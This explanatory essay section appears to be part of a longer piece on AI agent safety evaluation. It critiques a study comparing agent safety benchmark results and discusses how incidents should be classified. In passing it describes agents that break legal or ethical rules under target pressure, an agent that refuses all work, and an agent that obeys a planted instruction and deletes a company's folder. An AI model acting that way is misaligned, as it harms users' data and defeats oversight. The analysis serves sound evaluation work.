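Even a well-defined category is of limited use if the tests for it give conflicting results. Li and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks (standard sets of tests) published between April 2023 and March 2026. They then ran 12 models on three of the benchmarks and used published results for the same models on a fourth.

AgentHarm measures whether an agent carries out harmful requests from its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection. ODCV-Bench puts an agent under pressure to meet a target and records whether it breaks legal or ethical rules to do so. The table gives the rate of unsafe results for six of the models, so lower is better.

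| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the benchmarks rank the models in the same order and close to 0 when there is no common order. For the 11 models with complete results, W was 0.10 (p = 0.94). They conclude that there is no evidence the benchmarks agree, and that the choice of benchmark can reverse which model is judged safer.

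Some disagreement is to be expected, because a model can be good at refusing a criminal's request and bad at ignoring instructions in an email. InjecAgent also adds almost nothing to the comparison, because 10 of the 11 models scored zero on it. The study used 50 cases from each of AgentHarm and InjecAgent, enough to separate Grok 4.20 from the other models on AgentHarm but too few to rank models that scored 4% and 6%.

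The AgentDojo results are harder to accept. Three of the strongest models failed every time on AgentDojo and never on InjecAgent, although both benchmarks test prompt injection. *On Task, Off Track* ran newer models on AgentDojo and found that standard attacks with a fixed goal succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. The attacks and models differed, but a drop from 100% to 2.2% or less would still be surprising.

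A reversed scale could produce this pattern. Li and colleagues calculated the unsafe rate as one minus AgentDojo's security score, which would be wrong if that score already counted successful attacks. Their explanation is that highly capable agents follow all instructions, including planted ones. They cite the models' similar rankings across four of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces as support. But the rankings would be just as similar if the scale were reversed in all four, so they don't show which explanation is right.

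The answer affects the study's main result. W, recalculated from the printed rates with the usual correction for ties, is about 0.19. Reversing the AgentDojo rates raises it to about 0.56, which would be moderate agreement, though Grok 4.20 alone would account for about half of the variation behind that figure. Until somebody checks the original scores, the study is weak evidence that safety benchmarks contradict one another.

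Its catalogue doesn't depend on this calculation and is more informative. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses all work could get a perfect score. Nine focus on multi-agent risks, but none tests how one agent's error cascades through others. None of the 40 focuses mainly on robustness, a category that includes errors that build up over a long job. A company that counted benchmarks per category would think multi-agent risks were well covered, even though the failures that matter most for complexity are largely untested.

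### One shared taxonomy or several

The argument for a shared taxonomy is that it makes comparison possible. Slattery and colleagues observe that people use the same word for different AI risks and different words for the same risk. With common labels, researchers can query thousands of pages at once. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes such a project, in which the MIT team and CSET mapped more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents onto common taxonomies of risks, industries and stages of development. Li and colleagues want benchmark developers to use shared risk categories and a common set of eight to ten benchmarks.

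Galdon Clavell and colleagues think the field needs several taxonomies because people classify risks for different purposes. Auditors want to know what can go wrong, developers want to know at which stage to act, and governments may first have to agree on principles. The case of the deleted folder supports this view. A single scheme that recorded the attacker, the changed goal, the permission, the missing approval and the lost backup would need at least five dimensions, and most users would ignore most of them.

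Companies could instead share the facts of an incident and let each user classify them. For the deleted folder, a common record would show what the agent read, whether somebody had planted an instruction in it, which tool the agent called, whose permissions it used, who approved the action, and whether anyone restored the data. An analyst could use those six facts to classify the case under every scheme in the table, but could not tell from the label "goal hijacking" alone whether the company recovered its drawings.

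This approach takes more effort per incident, and the questions still need careful wording. "Was it intentional?" has two defensible answers here, so a better question is "Did somebody plant the instruction?", which has only one. Investigators won't always know the answer, and companies may prefer not to share it.

Records of facts also stay useful longer than categories. In 2026, Microsoft added a category for goal hijacking, which the first version had not clearly distinguished from agent compromise. A company that had stored only the label "agent compromise" might see its count fall the next year even if the attacks had not changed. If it had also recorded the facts of each incident, it could reclassify the old incidents and compare the two years.
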